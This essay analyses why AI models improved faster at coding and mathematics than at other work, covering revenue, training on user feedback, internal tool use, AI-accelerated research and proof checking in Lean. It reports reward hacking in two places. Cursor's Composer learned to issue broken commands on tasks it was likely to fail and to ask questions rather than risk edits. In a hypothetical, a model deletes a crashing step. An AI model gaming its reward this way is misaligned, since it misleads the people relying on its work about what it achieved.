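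Demand for other kinds of agent may be just as strong. Anthropic reports that its office agent, Cowork, gained users faster after its January 2026 launch than Claude Code had at the same stage (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). Cowork had better models and a much larger customer base, but its growth is still a reason to doubt that only programmers were willing to adopt an agent that worked.

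Coding's share of Anthropic's revenue has to be estimated. TickerTrends estimates that Claude Code was bringing in about $14.5 billion a year in July 2026, or 22% of the company's annualized revenue of roughly $65 billion. If that estimate is right, coding's total share must be higher, because the makers of other coding products also pay for Claude through the API. In August 2025, Cursor and GitHub Copilot alone reportedly accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in annualized revenue.

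OpenAI's coding revenue is even less certain. Its total annualized revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. 网易科技's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, names coding software as one of the main sources of growth. TickerTrends estimated in August that Codex was earning $8.8 billion a year, but it got this number by assuming that Codex brings in 45% of OpenAI's business revenue.

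Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, surveyed 495 American business decision-makers in November 2025. It credited Anthropic with 54% of spending on coding models and 40% of all business spending on language models, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In its own report on 2025, Menlo estimated that companies spent $4.0 billion on AI coding tools. That was 55% of their spending on AI tools for particular departments but only 11% of the $37 billion they spent on generative AI overall, so coding's share of corporate AI spending depends on which total is used. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Cursor, calls coding an "order-of-magnitude outlier" among business uses, as quoted by MBI Deep Dives.

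### How a correction becomes a training task

Programmers give AI companies information as well as money. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The agent edits three files and runs the shop's tests. Two tests fail, so it changes its code until they pass. The programmer accepts the changes to two files, rewrites the third, and tells the agent that discounts must never apply to gift cards.

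The software can record all of this. The test results show whether the code ran as intended, the accepted files show what the programmer was willing to keep, and the rewritten file shows a better answer. The remark about gift cards reveals a requirement the tests missed.

A company can train on these signals directly by rewarding the model for edits that users keep. It can also turn the session into an RL task, with tests based on the programmer's final version, including one for gift cards. If the company isn't allowed to use the customer's code, its staff can still notice that the model often gets discount rules wrong and build similar tasks from public code.

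People in most other professions leave AI companies less of a record of their work. A lawyer who gets a memo from a chatbot will often correct it in a word processor, where the AI company can't see the changes. Programmers write, test and correct their work in the same place. Part of the benefit of having many programmers as customers therefore comes from how programmers work, and the same number of lawyers would provide less of it.

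Contracts also limit what data AI companies can use. By default, Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on data from business and API customers. The rules for individuals are looser. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions, and OpenAI trains on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out.

The customers who bring in most of the money therefore mostly don't supply training data. Usage fees, mostly from businesses, make up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Individual subscribers still produce more data than one would expect from what they pay. Willison, who pays Anthropic $100 a month, calculated that his use of Claude Code over 30 days would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. He is a fairly heavy user, so most subscribers probably get less usage per dollar.

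### What Cursor gained from its users

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of training on user behaviour. In September 2025 it described how it trains Tab, the model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor releases a version of the model, records which suggestions users accept, adjusts the weights and releases the next version, all within about two hours. Customers can use a privacy setting to stop Cursor from training on their behaviour.

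Its example of a scoring rule gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected score for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so the model learns to make a suggestion when its chance of being right is higher than that.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The training mainly removed bad suggestions. Programmers surely appreciated this, but the result doesn't show that the model had learned to write code it couldn't write before.

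In March 2026 Cursor reported doing the same with Composer, its agent for longer tasks. In a comparison with the previous version, users kept about 2% more of the agent's edits and sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned to cheat by issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding those attempts instead of penalizing them. Later it also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it lost no points for code it hadn't written.

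User feedback improves coding products, but the measured gains are small compared with the rise from 33% to 81% on SWE-bench Verified in about 17 months. The comparison is imperfect because many small updates can add up and the larger companies don't publish results like Cursor's. Still, Cursor is the best-documented case, and it offers little support for the idea that user feedback produced most of AI's progress in programming.

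### Strong coding models with little coding revenue

Several Chinese companies had little revenue or feedback from programmers but did not fall far behind in coding, which suggests that neither is essential. MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model, released in February 2026, solved 80.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. MiniMax's revenue in 2025 was about $79 million, much of it from companion chatbots and video generation. Anthropic's was $4.6 billion, 58 times as much.

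MiniMax also publishes its models' weights, so anyone can run them without paying the company or sending it any data. MiniMax and other Chinese developers could use the same public code as everyone else and turn it into training tasks, as DeepSeek did. This fits the view that programming is easy to train on, even for a company with few programmers among its paying customers.

The comparison relies on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed test that developers have had plenty of time to prepare for. Some customers think the cheaper models are good enough. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that some open models are "as good without the price tag" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Other customers acted as if the difference mattered. Across more than 200 companies tracked by the analytics firm Weave, the cost per Claude Code user more than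 doubled in the first half of 2026, yet the number of active users tripled, according to 虎嗅网. Habit may explain why some existing users stayed, but it can't explain why so many new people started using a product that was getting more expensive.

Imitation is the more serious problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax and said the company had targeted coding by agents. If the accusation is right, MiniMax benefited from Anthropic's investment without needing its customers. MiniMax's results would then show that a company can stay close behind the leading models without much coding revenue, but not that those models would have improved as quickly if nobody had paid for them.

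Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, combined the two approaches. Cursor had one of the largest collections of data on how programmers use AI, but it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor estimated that its own additional training accounted for about three quarters of the computing power used to train the finished model. Comparing Composer 2 with versions of Kimi K2.5 trained for just as long, some with Cursor's user data and some without, would show how much that data improves the model.

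## Engineers building tools for themselves

Cursor collected its data on programmers from customers, but an AI company can also learn from the programmers it employs. If they use the company's models in their own work, a practice called dogfooding, the models could get better at programming even if the company had no customers and nobody decided to prioritize programming. The people who build the models would only have to improve what they use and understand.

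### What programmers can do without outside help

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model to fix a crash in some data-processing code, and the model stops the crash by deleting the step that caused it. She notices within minutes that half the data is missing, and she knows what a proper fix looks like. She can save the broken program, write a test that counts the records, and have a new training task within hours. If the coding tool is at fault rather than the model, she can message a colleague who maintains it and may get a corrected version the same day.

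All of this is harder with a legal memo. The engineer can't tell that the memo missed a shortened notice period, so the company has to ask a lawyer. If two lawyers each spend half an hour on every one of 500 memos, the review takes 500 hours and costs $200,000 at $400 an hour. The company has to pay for another review when it trains the next model. Medical advice can be even harder to check, because two doctors may agree on a diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

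Hiring experts doesn't fully solve the problem. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to do the job. An engineer with no legal training would struggle to tell if a contractor had done this when writing a legal rubric.

Expertise matters within software too. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", with a flaw that only someone experienced would recognise. A company without such engineers might have rewarded the model for the proposal.

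The survey also suggests that staff would notice a model's failures at debugging sooner and more often than its failures at design. Of the respondents, 55% used Claude daily for debugging and 42% used it daily to understand existing code, but they mostly did high-level design themselves.

### How Claude Code began

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and built several prototypes to learn how the company's API worked. One ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and could tell him what music he was listening to. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview with the tool's makers, Cherny said there was "no master plan" and that the tool became useful once he let it write code and run commands.

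He released a version to colleagues that November. *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reports that about 20% of Anthropic's engineers used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. The company debated whether to keep it internal, then released a preview in February 2025. By September, more than 80% of the engineers who wrote code were using it every day.

Employees didn't have to pay for Claude Code, so these figures show that it was useful to engineers but not how much customers would pay. The team responded quickly to its colleagues. Orosz reports that about a dozen people made 60 to 100 internal releases and roughly one public release a day. Cat Wu, the product manager, told Latent Space that most features came from engineers building what they wished the product had.

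The terminal tool was a surprise, but Cherny described more of a plan to focus on coding in a later interview, Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. He said Anthropic had long focused on coding, and that any product it made "needed to be coding-related", partly because this would help it build better coding models. Fortune (2026) also describes a roadmap in which Anthropic would develop strong coding abilities first and test its products on technical customers.

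Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already strong at coding before Claude Code existed, so Claude Code can't have caused that strength. Anthropic's earlier internal use of Claude might have contributed. Employees who answered an Anthropic survey recalled using Claude for 28% of their daily work in August 2024, but the company hasn't published evidence of how this use affected training.

The frequent releases also changed the tool around the model, not the model's weights. A good tool can greatly improve a model's results. On the Python tasks in *LoLBench* (2026), which involve substantial additions to large programs, Claude Opus 5 completed 32% with Claude Code and 8% with OpenCode, another coding tool. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI's models scored higher in the company's own Codex tool than with a plain command line, but the gap was 25% for GPT-5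 and only 4% for the newer GPT-5.4. Stronger models may depend less on the tool.

### OpenAI's engineers and Codex

In autumn 2024, OpenAI's leaders made an autonomous software engineer one of the company's main goals for 2025, according to Gergely Orosz (2026), in *How Codex is built*. Its programmers' expertise still mattered. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, the researcher Hanson Wang explained that OpenAI's models had become excellent at programming contests but often wrote code that a professional wouldn't accept into a shared project. A programmer could see this problem by reading the code, though contest scores would have hidden it. OpenAI therefore trained the model behind Codex to match professional engineers' taste.

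Engineers who test a product by using it themselves can also fit it too closely to their own way of working. OpenAI gave an early version of Codex to outsiders, and many didn't find it very useful. OpenAI's staff were getting better results because they ran many tasks at once and kept whatever worked. The company then changed how it introduced Codex so that new users would work the same way.

*How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's engineers didn't do most of their AI work in Codex until December 2025. The legal, finance and recruiting departments followed around April 2026, so some of OpenAI's lawyers and accountants can now notice Codex's failures in their own work. The Next Web reports that about 17% of organisations and under 1% of individuals outside the company used Codex, and that OpenAI didn't disclose whether it encouraged employees to use it.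 Use inside an AI company is therefore a poor guide to demand elsewhere.

### Software that AI engineers rarely write

If AI progress came mainly from engineers improving the tools they use themselves, models would be better at writing Python and working in a terminal than at working with the software that banks and factories use. Skill at writing machine-learning code is a poor test of this explanation, because a company that wanted to automate AI research would favour that skill anyway.

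Cherny told Platformer that coding is "solved" only for the kind of code he writes, in fairly new and simple programs, and not for some customers' large, complicated systems. Those systems are commercially important. Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* reports that IBM lost $40 billion in market value when Anthropic published a blog post about using Claude Code to understand COBOL.

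Several groups have tested models on less familiar kinds of software:

- Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes (2026), in *Legacy-Bench*, asked agents to repair, extend and translate old programs, nearly half of them in COBOL.
- Cosine's *Benchmarking Specialist Programming Languages* includes ABAP, which runs SAP's business software, and Verilog, which engineers use to design chips.
- Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, had models write control programs for simulated factory equipment.
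- Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026), in *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, used Claude Code to move 12 features of a company's business system from Visual Basic 6 to C#.
- Kim, Uhlig and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal-Bench-LILT*, collected problems that arise in non-English software, such as text encoding.

| Kind of software | Model or agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | GPT-5.3-Codex | 34.8% of tasks |
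| COBOL | Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% of tasks |
| ABAP and Verilog | GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Devstral | mostly 20–30% of tasks |
| Factory control | GPT-5.5 | 84% of easy cases, 25% of hard cases |
| Visual Basic 6 to C# | Claude Code | 92% equivalence on simple features, 47% on complex ones |
| Non-English software | best of six models | 63.1% of tasks |

The models in Legacy-Bench score above 70% on two popular tests of modern programming, so their COBOL results are low by comparison. The factory results have more to do with difficulty than with an unfamiliar language. GPT-5.5 evidently knows the language, since it passed most of the easy cases. The hard cases required it to coordinate separate jobs that shared equipment, and it had only one attempt and could not run its program first. Difficulty could also explain the drop on complex Visual Basic features.

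COBOL is better evidence of a language gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 54.2% of the Legacy-Bench tasks in Java 7, which is also old, but did three times worse in COBOL. Tchourakov and colleagues, whose company sells a coding agent, attribute COBOL's difficulty largely to silent errors. In one payroll task, an agent deducted $275 for health insurance instead of $125, but the program still ran and produced plausible output. A faulty Java program often stops and reports where it failed, so the agent can try again. COBOL may therefore lag partly because mistakes are harder to detect, which would be an example of the verifiability explanation within programming.

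Lack of effort also seems to matter. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes a small model, trained specifically on COBOL, that solved 44.7% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt. GPT-4o, a much larger general model from 2024, scored nearly 30 points lower. Training could evidently improve performance on COBOL, at least from that low starting point.

Newer models may have closed much of the gap for one common job, translating COBOL into Java. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) combines scores for 30 programs in modern languages and 10 in COBOL, so the COBOL score is four times the overall score minus three times the score for modern languages. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, this gives

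4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8 ≈ 70%

The model did about as well with COBOL as with modern languages. However, it only had to read COBOL, not write it, and Vals AI gives credit for each hidden test a program passes, even if others fail. These results can't be compared directly with those from Legacy-Bench.

### Engineers' habits or public code?

Programmers also wrote the public code that models learn from. Python and JavaScript dominate open-source projects, while banks keep most of their COBOL private. A company with no programmers would therefore see much the same pattern in a model trained on public code.

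Models perform better in Python than in other languages, which fits both causes. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can write a test that reproduces a reported bug. Python was the only language with above-average results in all 12 combinations of model and method, and the paper lists the amount of Python in training data and the design of methods around Python as possible reasons. *Multi-LCB* (2026) provides clearer evidence about data. Two models not specifically trained in multiple languages solved over 60% of problems in Python but under 30% in other languages.

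Models' strengths can also influence which tools engineers choose. Orosz reports that the Claude Code team chose TypeScript and React, two common tools for building web applications, because Claude was already good at them. If engineers switch to the languages that models write best, their habits will match the models' strengths even if dogfooding has no effect on training.

Java is probably common in public code but less central to AI companies' own tools, so it helps to separate the effect of dogfooding from that of training data. In tests of agents on real software problems, *RepoLaunch* (2026) found Java the easiest language and Rust the hardest, and suggested that the amount of training data might be responsible. If dogfooding were the cause, Rust should have been easier than Java, since OpenAI wrote Codex's command-line tool in Rust. But the tasks differed between languages. In *LoLBench*,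 for example, the best agent completed 32% of the Python tasks and only 11% to 14% of those in Java, Go, Rust and C/C++. No agent completed a task in TypeScript, even though Claude Code is written in it.

Vals AI reduces this problem by having models translate each modern program into four other languages, so it tests all five languages on mostly the same programs. Average scores across 79 models were 23.1% for Java, 22.9% for Python, 22.6% for Kotlin, 22.2% for C++ and 21.9% for Rust. Python's large lead disappears when the programs are similar. However, translation is an easier test of language skill than writing from scratch, because the model has a working program to follow.

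Rust allows a more specific test. According to Orosz, the Codex team chose it for reasons including speed and fewer outside dependencies, even though Codex was initially better at TypeScript. The team expected the model to catch up. If using Rust every day helped OpenAI improve its models' Rust, those models should now be relatively better at it than Anthropic's.

The Vals AI scores show no such advantage. Rust scores are on average 0.4 points below each model's own average for the five languages, both for the 11 OpenAI models in the table and for Anthropic's 11. Codex is only one of OpenAI's programs, and Anthropic's engineers may use Rust too, so this comparison could have missed a small effect. Dogfooding could also have helped with every language at once, which comparisons between languages can't detect. For example, an engineer who teaches a model not to delete a crashing step has taught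 it something useful in Rust, Python and COBOL.

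## Automating AI research as a reason to favour coding

A model that writes better code can also help build its successor. Engineers at an AI company spend much of their time on the software that prepares data, trains models and tests them. Better coding could speed up this research, and faster research could improve the company's models in every field. If so, a model's coding ability is worth more to the company than the revenue it brings in from customers.

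Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million improving its model at either law or programming, and expects $30 million in extra sales from either. A model that programs better would also make the company's own research 5% faster. If a year of research is worth $1 billion to the company, the extra speed adds $50 million, which brings the value of the programming investment to $80 million. The company would choose programming even if the extra sales from law were twice as high. But if its researchers mostly wait for chips rather than for code, it would not gain the extra $50 million.

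### When companies gave this reason

According to a Tubegraph summary of a 2025 interview, Sholto Douglas, the Anthropic researcher who also called coding a huge market, said the company prioritized coding as the first step in accelerating AI research. He estimated that coding agents made engineers 1.5 times as fast in areas they knew well and 5 times as fast in unfamiliar ones.

The benefit was uncertain at the time. In an early 2025 trial, METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. In a later trial, METR estimated that AI reduced the time by 18% for returning developers, but the margin of error included no effect. Anthropic's engineers may have gained more than these developers, but METR has also found that people's estimates of their own speed-up can be unreliable.

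TBPN Digest (2026) reports that Douglas ranked fields more explicitly in February 2026, describing coding, AI research and general science as the direct path to artificial general intelligence and leaving out robotics.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By October, self-improvement was central to Anthropic's share prospectus. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", or having models build better models, as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise.

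All these statements came after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 had shown that models could be good at programming, so hindsight may have influenced them. In July 2023, before coding agents worked, OpenAI announced that it wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, a system that would work on making AI safe, but the announcement concerned safety research and didn't single out programming. The evidence that the research motive influenced spending on coding in 2023 and 2024 is therefore weak. The evidence is stronger for the period since then, because Douglas gave his reason before the big improvement in coding agents at the end of 2025.

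### Code and output at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, has the most detailed figures on what AI contributes inside a company. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

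In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing.

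In July METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher who had spent half of the working day coding. A standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the time:

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The researcher would be about 2.8 times as productive. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the figure falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It would fall further if Claude uses more lines than a person would for the same task, and rise if AI also helps with work other than coding.

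### Has research become faster?

Higher output matters for the argument only if it makes the models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside attempt to find out whether it does. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

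The main public measurement of acceleration comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, so outsiders can't reproduce the result from released models alone.

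METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Anthropic has an interest in telling investors that its research is accelerating, but it also had a reason to report a low number, because its safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

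Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why researchers must work much more than twice as fast to double progress. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, overall progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power for training. Suppose each supplied half of the old rate. If computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total:

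0.5 + (3 × 0.5) = 2

Finding better algorithms also takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra settles on roughly ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

The same reasoning makes the July estimate look small. If researchers were 2.8 times as productive, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast as before, and overall progress would be only 1.3 times as fast. Either AI was helping researchers with much more than code by October, or the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

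Even a doubling would not explain programming's early lead. METR's comparison starts the faster period in October 2025, long after models had become better at programming than at law or tax, so only the hope of faster research could have influenced the earlier effort. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, and how far the result extends to other work is uncertain. The claim that faster research improves models at all kinds of work is therefore mostly a prediction.

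### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

Research also requires deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from coding. The model being tested describes an experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 always writes the code and runs it on a single chip, and the tested model reads the results and decides what to do next. The tested model has up to 40 hours of chip time for each of eight tasks, which include selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same tasks with the same coding model, and compared each AI model with the best human attempt.

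If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Each attempt cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

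Models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but their final scores doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found no component new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either.

TasteVal's tasks are deliberately easy to check, usually in under ten minutes. In a rare test of how performance changes when the same work is made harder to check, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and all the scores on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

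Models do worse when there is no score at all. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test kept 92 pairs with clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues put human agreement at 77%, and random guessing would give 50%. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on pairs where the proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

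The two tests differ in subject as well as verifiability. TASTE covers safety research and scores answers against human opinion, while TasteVal covers model training and measures results. Each model's score on TASTE also has a margin of error of about ten points. But judgement is behind in other tests too. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with papers that people published in four fields, including machine learning systems and code generation. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was taking, but weaker at turning them into concrete approaches. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

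AI companies have as much reason to want good research judgement as almost any other skill. They also don't need to hire experts to teach it, because their own staff are experts. If companies' priorities were enough to explain uneven progress, judgement should have improved about as fast as coding. It has improved more slowly, which is evidence for the verifiability explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive because, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out, companies may not yet be training directly for this skill.

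### Machine learning compared with other programming

If companies favour coding mainly to automate AI research, models should improve faster at machine-learning engineering than at other programming that is just as easy to check and has more customers. The opposite should happen if companies favour coding mainly for revenue.

Few tests are similar enough to compare. Anthropic's essay gives rough scores over time for SWE-bench, in which a model fixes software bugs, and CORE-Bench, in which it runs the code behind a published paper to reproduce the results. Percentage points are a poor unit of progress, so the table uses log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the score as a fraction. Its values are based on the assumptions that Anthropic's "low single digits" means 3% and that a test is saturated at 95%.

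| Test | Starting score | Time to saturation | Gain in log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | about 3% | 24 months | 0.27 |
| CORE-Bench | about 20% | 15 months | 0.29 |

The rates are almost the same, so AI did not clearly improve faster on research tasks than on ordinary software. However, a point of log-odds may not represent the same improvement on both tests. CORE-Bench also tests running research code more than building AI models, and it includes papers from medicine and social science.

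TasteVal is closer to AI companies' own work, and its results fit the prediction better. Before December 2025, the multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points that models gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but since then it has doubled with every 4.6 points. Models have therefore become efficient at AI experiments faster than expected from the earlier trend and their general progress. Nobody has measured ordinary programming in the same way, so the same jump may have happened there.

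Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is rapid progress, but the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was. A direct test would ask the same models to speed up a database or a payroll system under the same rules.

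Practice is also more expensive in machine learning than in ordinary programming, even when the result is easy to check. Jaffe and Sherburn assume that a chip costs $2.50 an hour. At that rate, a 40-hour attempt on one chip costs $100, and 64 attempts at one task would cost $6,400. Running an ordinary program's tests costs almost nothing. If models are improving equally fast in both, companies may be putting more effort into machine learning. That would support the research motive, but only spending records could confirm it.

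### Is broad automation worth more?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, disputed the premise in March 2025, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They argued that research and development accounts for a modest share of economic growth, whereas AI that could do ordinary jobs would add an enormous amount of labour. They also thought that a model that could do a researcher's whole job would need so many skills that it could already do much other work. On this view, a company that concentrates on automating research neglects most of the value. Soon afterwards they helped to found Mechanize, which started with coding environments despite their broad view of AI's value.

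The value of research to an AI company can differ greatly from its value to the economy. A company that improves its models faster than its rivals can win customers in every field, and Anthropic evidently treats this as a matter of survival in its prospectus. A company can also benefit without automating a researcher's whole job. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. METR's findings support that argument, since METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI even though AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

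The work people still do limits how much automation can speed up AI research. If they still do 20% of the work at the old speed, research can't become more than five times as fast, however quick the models are. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck. As models take over more of the coding, a company that wants faster research gains less from improving their coding and more from improving their judgement, where they are weakest and their answers are hardest to check.

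## Why mathematics advanced quickly with few paying customers

Mathematics is the hardest case for the idea that revenue explains uneven AI progress. Models improved at it about as fast as they improved at programming, but hardly anyone pays for research-level proofs. Students pay for help with homework, but that can't explain why companies kept improving their models' mathematical ability after the models could do most homework.

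### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in a hard American high-school contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

Models took longer to solve research-level problems. On FrontierMath's main set, Epoch AI lists GPT-4o at 0% in November 2024, o1 at 9% a month later and GPT-5 at 25% in August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from a company that favoured coding, scored only 5% that September. According to QbitAI's September 2026 article *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, the best score on the hardest tier rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% fourteen months later.

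During 2026 models also began to solve famous open problems:

| Date | Problem | What it asks | Model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance problem | How many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? | OpenAI |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | Can the equations for fluid flow break down, with speeds growing without limit? | OpenAI |
| October | Unique Games Conjecture | Is it infeasible for computers to beat the standard approximations on many optimization problems? | OpenAI |
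| November | Riemann hypothesis | Where does a function linked to the prime numbers equal zero? | Anthropic |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the Unique Games proof in his October 2026 post *The Mathocalypse*. The proof was one of 706 results that OpenAI released together, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

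### Why a mathematics task is cheap to make

Suppose a training task is to count the ways to cover a two-by-ten board with dominoes. The answer is 89, and a program can grade any attempt by checking whether the model's final number matches. The developer doesn't need a copy of a website, a folder of realistic documents or a second model with a rubric. Barber and Denain point out that most mathematics problems don't need an environment, because the model can solve them without tools.

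One such idea can also produce many tasks, because a short program can compute the answer for a board of any length. A board eleven squares long, for example, has 144 coverings. Near-copies soon become too easy to teach a model much, so developers still need people to think of new kinds of problem.

The weakness of this method is that a model can get 89 from a bad argument or a lucky guess. That matters little in a contest graded only on the answer, but a research result needs a sound argument. The unit distance problem, for example, has no numerical answer that a grader could know in advance.

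### How Lean grades a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program at its core checks that each step of a proof follows from the definitions, the basic assumptions and earlier results.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers, *a* = 2*m* and *b* = 2*n*, is even, the model has to supply a whole number *k* and prove that *a* + *b* = 2*k*. If it supplies *k* = *m* + *n*, the rules of arithmetic turn 2*m* + 2*n* into 2(*m* + *n*), and Lean accepts the proof. If it supplies *m* + *n* + 1, no valid steps lead to the equation, so Lean rejects the proof and the attempt scores 0. As with a program's tests, nobody has to read the attempt. Unlike most tests, the check covers every case, because the proof holds for all even numbers.

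Mathematicians normally break a long proof into lemmas, smaller results needed along the way, and Lean can check each one separately. A developer can therefore reward partial progress on a theorem without asking anyone to judge how promising the attempt looks.

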